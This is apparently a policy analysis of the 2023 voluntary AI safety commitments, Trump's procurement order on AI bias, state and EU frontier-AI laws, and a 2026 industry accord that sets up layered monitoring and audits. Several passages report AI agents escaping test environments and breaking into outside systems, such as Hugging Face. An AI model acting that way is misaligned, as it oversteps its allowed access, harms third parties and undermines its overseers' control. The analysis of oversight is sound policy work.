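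Under the memo from Vought, the budget office's director, agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo does not require vendors to run any particular test, but an agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of a state or foreign government. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

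Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its guidance in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued AI contract rules in October without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives their effective date as 19 October.

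Vought's memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had told its acquisition leaders how to support the two principles.

Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported on 3 December that the administration had also withdrawn Education Department guidance on AI bias in schools. It was one of more than 100 guidance documents withdrawn, so AI may not have been the main target.

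### A company with both a promise and a contract

A company can keep its 2023 promises on bias and also comply with Trump's procurement order. The order's definition of DEI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so some tests for discrimination could help a vendor win a contract.

The order's neutrality principle is mainly about judgments that developers deliberately build into a model. The 2023 promises don't distinguish between deliberate and unintentional bias, so they also cover prejudices that a model picks up from its training data.

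Suppose a company that made the 2023 commitments wants to sell a new model to a federal agency, which will use it to assess job applications. The table shows five tests the company could run.

| Test | Counts towards the 2023 promise on testing? | Helps show compliance with the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate identical applications under names that suggest different races or sexes | Yes | Yes, because the order objects to race and sex discrimination |
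| Rate identical applications that differ only in the applicant's age or disability | Yes | Hardly, because the order's definition mentions only race and sex |
| Ask for praise of different racial groups and compare the refusals | Yes | Yes, because Trump gives a failure of this kind as an example |
| Ask for the best case for each side of a political dispute and compare the answers | Arguably, since the text does not define bias | Yes, because the budget office mentions tests of this kind |
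| Check factual answers about historical figures | Only if the errors reveal bias | Yes, under truth-seeking |

The first and third tests clearly serve both purposes. But running all five would not be enough to keep the sixth promise, which requires a public report, because the procurement guidance lets the company give its results to the agency alone.

A conflict is more likely when the company tries to fix any bias it finds. In the first test, suppose the model recommends interviews for 60% of applications with one set of names and 52% of the same applications with another. The company could train the model to ignore names, which should satisfy everyone. If it instead instructed the model to favour the lower-scoring group until the rates matched, an official could reasonably call that racial discrimination, which the order treats as a form of DEI.

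Many real cases would be harder to classify. If a company changes its training data so that a model stops associating engineers with men, one official might consider the change a correction, while another might consider it a manipulation of "sexual representation in model outputs", which the order also counts as DEI. Only the procurement order has a financial penalty, so a cautious company would probably give more weight to how officials might view such a change than to its 2023 promise.

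The order gives vendors some protection by telling the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and by letting companies be open about ideological judgments through disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results. The industry still had concerns. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major issues with a draft of the GSA's contract terms, including its "unbiased AI principles". All three named companies had made the 2023 commitments, but their objections concerned several parts of the draft, so they are not evidence that the companies wanted to defend their work on discrimination.

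### Whether the earlier work on bias was ideological

The administration argues that developers made their models less accurate to promote a political view. In the order, Trump gives three examples without naming the models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump said when he announced the order that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

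The examples support part of this argument. Attempts to correct bias can introduce errors, and users may not know that a developer has made a political choice for them. The government is entitled to reject a product that gets basic history wrong. But three examples can't establish how common such failures are. They are also a poor argument against testing for discrimination, because a model that praises every racial group except white people discriminates by race, and red-teaming under the 2023 promise should have caught that.

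Critics on both sides have attacked the order. Brookings asks what freedom from DEI would mean in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms must discriminate. The free-market R Street Institute broadly supported the AI Action Plan, but its *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* calls the plan's provisions on ideological bias unnecessary regulation.

The strongest objection is that the order is not itself neutral. Trump includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Researchers disagree about both, but whether a hiring model treats equally qualified people differently is a factual question, and a developer may need such concepts to explain the result. Because the order requires models to prioritise scientific inquiry, it should allow developers to use them for this purpose. In practice, much depends on the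 officials who enforce the contracts, and Vought's milder wording gives them some discretion to apply the order sensibly.

### Anthropic's statement on political neutrality

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of having an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other AI regulations through Democratic states. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains that he was referring to the company's support for a California safety law and its opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

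Anthropic had a lot of government business to protect. It worked for the Pentagon and offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 through the GSA. On 21 October its chief executive replied publicly with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025).

Amodei rejected as unfounded the claim that Anthropic's models were uniquely biased, and cited two outside studies. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most major competitors' models. In a Stanford study, users rated many other companies' models as more biased than Anthropic's. Amodei also wrote that the system cards for Anthropic's latest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, showed rapid progress towards "our goal of political neutrality".

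These studies are a reasonable answer to the claim that Claude was unusually left-wing, but they don't show that it was neutral, and Amodei acknowledged that no model is fully balanced in every reply. The studies also don't address Sacks's main complaint, which was about state regulation. Amodei responded to that complaint separately by defending the California law, which is about disclosure and has little to do with whether a chatbot is woke.

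Amodei discussed only political bias under the heading "model bias", whereas the 2023 text had paired bias with discrimination. He was answering a political accusation, so his leaving out discrimination is only weak evidence that Anthropic's priorities had changed. In July 2026, the company's website still described research on discrimination.

Anthropic had made political neutrality a public goal by late 2025, but that does not show that it had cut back its tests for discrimination. The best way to find out, for Anthropic or any other developer, is to compare the bias sections of its 2024 and 2026 system cards, including which groups it tested for, how it ran the tests and whether it published the results. A shorter section would not prove that politics was responsible, because developers also retire tests that their models now pass easily. Most of the sixteen companies also have little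 published evidence from 2024 for comparison.

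## Whether later laws have ended the commitments by their own terms

The companies set no end date for the 2023 commitments. Under the duration clause in the White House's July 2023 text, they intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The clause does not mention who is president, so Trump's election could not trigger it, but a new law could. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on advanced AI models.

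Those laws have probably not ended the commitments as a whole, because none of them requires bug bounties, research into societal harms, or AI for public benefit. The promise to label AI-generated sound and images is the most likely to have expired.

### What could count as "regulations"

The White House most likely had federal law in mind, since it said in its July 2023 announcement that it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. If so, all eight commitments are still in effect, because Congress has not passed a law on frontier model safety. The federal rule that came closest, Biden's reporting requirement, ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

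But the drafters did not specify "federal regulations". A state law can also have much the same effect as a federal one. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* points out that California's 2025 act on frontier AI is not explicitly limited to developers based in the state, and anyone can read a safety framework that a company publishes to comply with it. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, he said California had a role in shaping AI policy "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

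The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws called a regulation, and the companies knew in July 2023 that it was coming. Still, it would be strange if a promise made at the White House, largely to benefit Americans, expired because of a law that protects Europeans. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe or sell a modified version there.

It is also unclear whether the promises end together or one at a time. The wording favours a single end date, since it treats "these voluntary commitments" as a group. But no legislature is likely to order companies to build AI that detects cancer, so if the law had to cover all eight promises, a company's promise on watermarks could remain in force decades after a law required them. The word "substantially" might let the promises end once laws covered six or seven of the issues, but the rest would then lapse with nothing to replace them. Ending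 each promise when the law covers its subject avoids both problems and better suits a stopgap, though it fits the wording less well.

The clause refers to regulations on the same issues, so a fairly weak law could be enough to end the commitments even if it doesn't impose the same duties. The law must also be in force, and whether it binds the company in question seems relevant too. Stability AI, for example, would have no obvious reason to consider itself released by a law that applies only to the largest developers.

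All of this concerns what the companies said they intended. A company can drop a voluntary promise before any law takes effect, or keep it afterwards.

### The laws and their dates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act overlaps most with the commitments. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes that Biden's revoked order used the same threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

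A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise, in a system card or elsewhere, its assessments of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

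The act mostly leaves the content of the safety rules to the company. For example, the company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but one that made little use of them could presumably say so. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final act does not. The 2023 promise is stricter than the law on this point, because the companies said they would draw on independent experts in testing their major new models.

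The act is also limited to catastrophic risks. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The poisoning of 20 people with a model's help would fall below the threshold, as would almost any harm from bias.

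New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations will carry fines of up to $3 million. Unlike California's act, New York's gives a state agency broad power to write further rules. If "regulations" in the duration clause means agency rules, as lawyers often use the word, New York may produce the first American regulations that satisfy the clause.

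California's AI Transparency Act, a 2024 law on labelling AI content, was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August 2026. It covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system.

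The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content, including text, was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that May to give generators already on the market until 2 December.

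The table sets these laws against the eight promises, as of early December 2026. "Frontier act" means California's 2025 law.

| Promise | Closest law in force | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Frontier act; EU AI Act | Large frontier developers; in the EU, developers of the most powerful models | In California, bias, other risks below the catastrophe threshold, and any firm duty to use outside testers |
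| 2. Sharing information | Frontier act; EU AI Act (incident reports) | All frontier developers; in the EU, developers of the most powerful models | Sharing between companies, and warnings about ways round safeguards before an incident |
| 3. Protecting weights | Frontier act; EU AI Act | As for testing | In California, a minimum level of security and a required programme to detect insider threats |
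| 4. Reports of flaws | None that requires a bounty | Nobody | Rewards for outsiders; California only gives the public a way to report critical incidents |
| 5. Labelling content | California's AI Transparency Act; EU AI Act | Makers of generators with over a million monthly users; in the EU, makers of generators of any size | Work with other companies on common technical standards |
| 6. Public reports | Frontier act | All frontier developers for basic facts; large ones for risk assessments | General weaknesses of the model, and its effects on fairness and bias |
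| 7. Harms to society | None that requires this research | Nobody | The whole promise, though other laws restrict discrimination and misuse of personal data |
| 8. Society's challenges | None | Nobody | The whole promise |

California now requires a company with a popular image generator to provide the identifying marks and detection tools it promised in 2023, which makes the fifth promise nearly redundant for that company. If a state law can end a promise and each promise can end separately, this one ended for that company in August 2026.

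The third promise is harder to judge. California's act addresses the same issue by requiring a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, and to follow that description. But a developer with poor security could comply by publishing a modest description and following it. Whether the act releases such a developer from its promise depends on how much weight one gives the word "issues".

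Bias is the biggest gap in the laws on frontier models, and New York's act will not fill it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act, which focuses on catastrophic risk, with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with subjects such as bias and discrimination. Those other laws tend to govern how a business uses AI to make decisions about people, and generally do not tell developers what to research. The promises on bias, which the Trump administration likes least, are therefore among the least likely to have lapsed.

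### The scope clause

How much of the commitments the laws could replace also depends on which models the commitments cover. Under the scope clause in the July 2023 text, promises about particular models cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. This limit applies to the promises on testing, protecting weights, rewarding reports of flaws, labelling and public reports.

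"Current" could mean the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier when a company releases a model. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented signatory from earlier, releases a model in November 2026. On a broad test of ability, the best model of July 2023 scores 40, Larkfield's new model scores 75, and its strongest rival's model scores 90.

If the frontier is fixed at 2023, Larkfield's model is well past it, and the company should have outside experts test the model, publish a report on it and include it in a bounty scheme. If the frontier moves, the model falls 15 points short and none of those promises applies, so Larkfield could release it untested without breaking its word. The company would still have to share information, research harms to society and help with society's challenges, because those three promises do not depend on a particular model.

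The fixed reading is better. The document is dated July 2023, refers to "currently released models" and then lists some, so the phrase naturally means the models of July 2023. On the moving reading, the promises would cover only the company in the lead, and a competitor slightly behind could ignore them. The White House is unlikely to have wanted that, since it invited seven companies to make the promises together.

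A fixed benchmark becomes outdated, and by 2026 even some small, cheap models were better than GPT-4. The text partly addresses this by limiting the red-teaming commitment to "major" releases and the public reporting commitment to "significant" ones. The September 2023 text has a different benchmark, so the answer for Adobe or Nvidia may differ from the answer for Google.

California's legislators also chose a fixed threshold, but theirs will be reviewed regularly, unlike the one in the 2023 commitments, which nobody is assigned to review. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier.

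If Larkfield trained its model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. California's frontier act would not apply to the model, so on the fixed reading, Larkfield's promise to test it would still matter in the United States.

### A pledge that Congress partly overtook

Congress did pass a law on the subject of a later Biden pledge, which makes that pledge a useful comparison. On 12 September 2024 the White House announced voluntary promises from AI developers on sexual images made or shared without consent. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had made the 2023 commitments, promised to source their training data responsibly and keep such images out of it. They also promised to stress-test their models to stop them from producing these images, and to remove nude images from training data where appropriate. Common Crawl,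 a nonprofit that collects web pages for others to use, made only the promise about sourcing data.

Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform requirements.

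The pledge and the act address the same harm at different stages. If a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it, the act applies to the student and the platform, while the pledge concerns the company that built the generator. That company could stop its stress tests and put nude images back into its training data without breaking the act's rules on publishing and removing images.

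If the 2024 pledge had contained the same duration clause as the 2023 commitments, a company could have argued that its promise was over because a federal law now covered the issue of AI-made sexual images. A critic could have replied that the issue was what AI models can produce, which the act does not regulate. The answer depends on how broadly one defines "issue", and the 2023 text gives no guidance on that. The critic would have the better case, because the promise was about building models and nothing in the act replaces it.

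The act also shows that Congress can still pass a law, after a change of president, on a subject that the last administration left to voluntary promises. But the act had overwhelming support from both parties, which measures on wider AI safety questions have not had.

### What companies and California have argued

No signatory is known to have said that its commitments lapsed because a law replaced them. Amazon and OpenAI still had pages about their promises online in 2026, the year California's frontier act took effect, though the pages may simply be old. Companies have little to gain from announcing that a promise has expired, since they would face no penalty for breaking it and the announcement would attract attention.

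California's act gives companies another reason to say little. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer said it still followed the 2023 commitments but had stopped testing whether its models could help with biological weapons, the attorney general might be able to use the statement against it. The law could therefore make such claims more meaningful, but also make cautious companies less willing to make them.

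California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, as *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported. It was the state's first big case against a frontier developer, and it followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two general statutes, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the frontier act. The act's definition of a critical safety incident may be part of the reason, because it requires death, injury or a catastrophe unless a model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

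The suit does not appear to rely on the 2023 commitments. The attorney general does not mention them in the introduction to the complaint. He instead accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

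The 2023 promises would have added little to this case. Their testing provisions mainly concern finding dangers before a company releases a model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models inside OpenAI. None of the eight specifically requires a company to contain a model while testing it. But the attorney general's approach could work for other promises, because he is treating a company's public assurances as statements that can mislead people, whether or not the company had a legal duty to make them.

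Four nonprofit groups brought a separate suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law. The first four had all made the 2023 commitments. In the opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, but not the companies' promises to the White House.

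### Federal efforts to override state laws

Most of the American law in the table comes from one state, and the Trump administration has been trying to limit such laws. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill. In a December letter, 24 attorneys general objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry that they feared would lead the agency to override state laws by itself, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

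Trump's December 2025 order on national AI policy told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT expects that the California and New York acts could be prime targets. The administration then released a policy framework that calls for overriding state laws, including those that regulate how companies develop AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one takes a court or Congress, and neither is known to have overridden California's frontier act.

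If a court did strike the act down, it would be unclear whether any promise that had lapsed because of it was back in force. The companies intended their promises to last "until" regulations came into force, and did not provide for them to revive if the regulations were later struck down. A company could argue that its promise ended permanently in January 2026. The better view is probably that a law the state had no power to pass never replaced the promises, but no company could be forced to accept that view.

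Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them. Such a law would not regulate the issues the companies made promises about, so the companies would have no new reason to treat the commitments as over. The commitments would then matter more, since they would again be among the few safety promises that American developers had made to the public.

By contrast, even a weak national standard for testing, security and public reports would meet the duration clause on those subjects more clearly than California's act does, because it would be the kind of federal law the White House expected in 2023. The companies could then say, with some justification, that those promises had ended, even if the law required less than they had promised.

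## The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page set of voluntary safety promises. It is the closest thing the 2023 commitments have to a successor. It covers fewer subjects, but it does cover who checks a company's safety work, which the 2023 text left open. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

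### From the summer's break-ins to the signing

In the months before the accord, three of the companies that signed it disclosed that their models had escaped test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Meanwhile, leaders of AI companies, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for frontier development to slow down. Trump opposed a slowdown, and said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that the race with China had no second place, according to the Associated Press.

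An agreement among the companies suited Trump better. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, China's president, and then drafted the text. Xi had visited Washington the week before the signing, so the drafting must have been quick. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the leaders had drafted the principles, so others may have edited his version.

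In 2023, by contrast, the White House presented the same text to all the companies. Companies that write their own promises know which controls are practical, but they have little reason to include a penalty or a duty to publish bad news.

Trump posted the document online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". On the same day, he signed an order to replace the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore applies to the advanced models that companies already build. Its name could mislead because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human.

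### The four layers of controls

The fullest published account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to put four things in place, which the accord calls "layers":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
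2. **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** This outside body makes its own assessment of whether the same controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

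If a model gets onto the internet during a test and the company's monitoring takes six hours to detect it, the staff who run the controls should stop the model and record what happened. The internal team should find out why detection was so slow. The auditor, who does not work for the managers involved, should check whether the repair would detect a second attempt. If the managers want to move on without a repair, someone other than those managers should tell the board committee.

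That last step, a separate route to the board, is worth having because an internal team can do little if executives ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

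The design resembles how American listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee of independent directors. In accounting, though, the law does much to make the checks useful. Companies follow common standards, a regulator inspects the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The accord has no equivalent of these. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices, so common standards may follow.

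### A possible law and a "morally binding" promise

The companies wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is much weaker than the White House's position in 2023, when it called that year's commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap before federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose and on which Congress is deadlocked.

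The companies were firmer in the next sentence of the accord, where they said they were committed to the four layers "regardless of whether this is required of companies".

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The phrase has no legal force, and the 2023 commitments were binding in the same sense. Trump said companies had reason to comply because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and because they would be "policing each other".

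The first part of this is plausible, because a serious accident could drive away a developer's customers and bring lawsuits. It is harder to see how the companies would police each other. They have a motive, since one company's accident could lead to rules for all of them. But under the four layers, each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and no company has a right to inspect a competitor. The regular meetings could let rivals ask each other awkward questions, if they are willing to answer the same questions themselves.

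### What the accord keeps, adds and leaves out

The table compares the accord with the eight promises of 2023 and then lists what is new.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | Company staff and outside experts test major new models | Monitoring during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Sharing information | With other companies and with governments | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
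| Protecting model weights | Yes | No |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Yes | No |
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | Yes | No |
| Public reports on new models | Yes | No |
| Research on bias, discrimination and privacy | Yes | No |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | Yes | No |
| Keeping models out of systems they should not enter | Not specifically | Yes |
| Internal team to check the controls | No | Yes |
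| Outside audit of the controls | No | Yes |
| Review by a board committee | No | Yes |

Only the first two promises clearly recur, and both have changed. In 2023 the companies promised that outside experts would test their models. Under the accord, an auditor examines the company's controls. A test might check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while an audit would check whether the company would have noticed that it could. Both are useful, and a good auditor would probably test some models as part of the audit. But a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who only reads its procedures and interviews its staff, which would not satisfy the 2023 promise.

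The accord is stronger than the 2023 text on unreleased models. Its controls apply during training and specifically cover hacking, so it would have been relevant to the attack on Hugging Face in a way that the earlier text was not.

The accord also partly settles what happens after a bad result, which the 2023 text left open. It requires companies to fix problems that the internal team or the auditors identify, but it sets no deadline and does not stop a company from releasing the model first.

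The accord's most damaging omission is public reporting. Important findings go to a board committee, and nothing in the known text requires the committee to share them. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord with Trump, said that the leaders would be "providing oversight and transparency", according to Scribner and colleagues, but the four layers provide only the oversight. Outsiders will still learn something from the risk summaries that California's frontier act requires.

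The accord does not mention bias, which fits the administration's hostility to work on the subject, but the omission is weak evidence of political pressure on the companies. The accord also leaves out watermarks, bug bounties and cancer research, none of which Trump had attacked. It was a response to models that hacked other people's computers, and a short text that a few companies agreed on in days was likely to be narrow.

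The accord also contains nothing about slowing down, although calls for a slowdown had helped bring about the meeting. A company can build more powerful models as fast as it likes, as long as it monitors them. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Whether it replaced the 2023 commitments

No published description of the accord, including ANI's, mentions a duration clause or a reference to the 2023 commitments. Either would be hard to miss in a one-page document, so the accord probably contains neither.

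If so, the accord neither withdrew nor renewed the older promises. A company that signed both sets of commitments can keep both. Google, for example, can report its auditors' findings to its board and also publish a system card.

The accord also did not trigger the duration clause in the 2023 commitments, because promises that the companies can break without penalty are not regulations. If Congress later wrote the four layers into law, a company might argue that its 2023 promise on testing had ended, but the law would not cover watermarks, bounties or bias.

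The four layers are meant to continue after a law passes, since the companies said they would follow them whether or not a law required it. On that wording, a weaker federal law would not release the companies from their promise, though they could still abandon it at any time.

### The companies that signed and those that did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference the same day.

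Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all made the 2023 commitments. xAI was never publicly named as a signatory to them, so its signature on the accord is a gain. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the White House listed SpaceX among the companies in December.

The other eleven companies from 2023 did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon are the surprising absences because, according to Stan, their representatives attended the White House meeting. Both had joined the first group in July 2023.

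Neither company is known to have explained its decision. Microsoft seems unlikely to have been generally reluctant to cooperate with the government, since it had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May. Perhaps the two companies did not consider themselves frontier developers in the relevant sense, since both sell access to other companies' models as well as building their own. However, Nvidia signed even though it is best known for making chips.

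Lack of time may also explain why some companies did not sign. A chief executive might want to consult the board before promising to set up a board committee, and the companies had little time to do so. If time was the obstacle, Microsoft and Amazon would probably have joined later, but the December meeting on carrying out the accord involved the same six companies. Some companies may also have disliked a text that a competitor had drafted.

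There is no public sign that the White House asked the other nine companies, which include Apple, IBM and Palantir, to sign. Most of the nine are not leading developers of frontier models, so leaving them out avoids a problem with the 2023 commitments, which asked very different businesses to make identical promises. It also means the new controls don't apply to a smaller developer whose image generator or chatbot causes serious harm.

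### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would consult the industry and, within days, name someone to oversee the accord.

The result was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of corporate audits that the accord resembles.

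This gives the accord a named group of officials who follow up on it, which the 2023 commitments never had. The Force can summon the companies and ask them for dates, but it is not known to have any power to inspect a company, see an auditor's report or punish a broken promise.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December Clayton's group met the six companies and agreed some. Semafor reported them first, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

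| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

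The board meeting is the least firm of these. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that companies "will aim" to hold it but had "committed" to having minimum standards.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting added "heft" to the agreement. That is fair, because it is possible to check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, whereas much of the 2023 text was too vague for such a check. The roadmaps should also be useful, because the companies agreed to announce them. A roadmap that names the controls and gives a date for each would let outsiders follow a company's progress.

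The order of the deadlines is awkward, though. Companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. The board committees are due to review compliance by the same day the standards are due, so a committee that meets on time may be looking at rules that are a few days old. It is also unlikely to have an auditor's report, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first round of meetings can therefore provide little evidence that the controls work.

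The known text also does not specify what makes an auditor or a board committee independent, which models count as frontier models, how much access an auditor should have, or how often audits should take place. Each company apparently sets its own minimum standards, so a company that tests its monitoring every week and one that tests it once a year could both report full compliance.

The deadlines guarantee little, as Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, illustrates. Suppose it had also signed the accord. On 30 December it hires a small consultancy to review only its controls against hacking. In January it adopts a minimum standard that describes what it already does, and its board committee meets for an hour. In August the consultancy reports that Larkfield's monitoring misses a third of its models' attempts to leave the test environment. The committee approves a plan to fix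 this by the following spring. In the meantime, Larkfield releases its next model and publishes nothing about the audit.

Larkfield would have met every deadline, and nothing in the known text forbids what it did. But because of the accord, the directors would have written notice of the flaw, which they might never have learned about otherwise. They would then find it harder to claim ignorance if a model later escaped.

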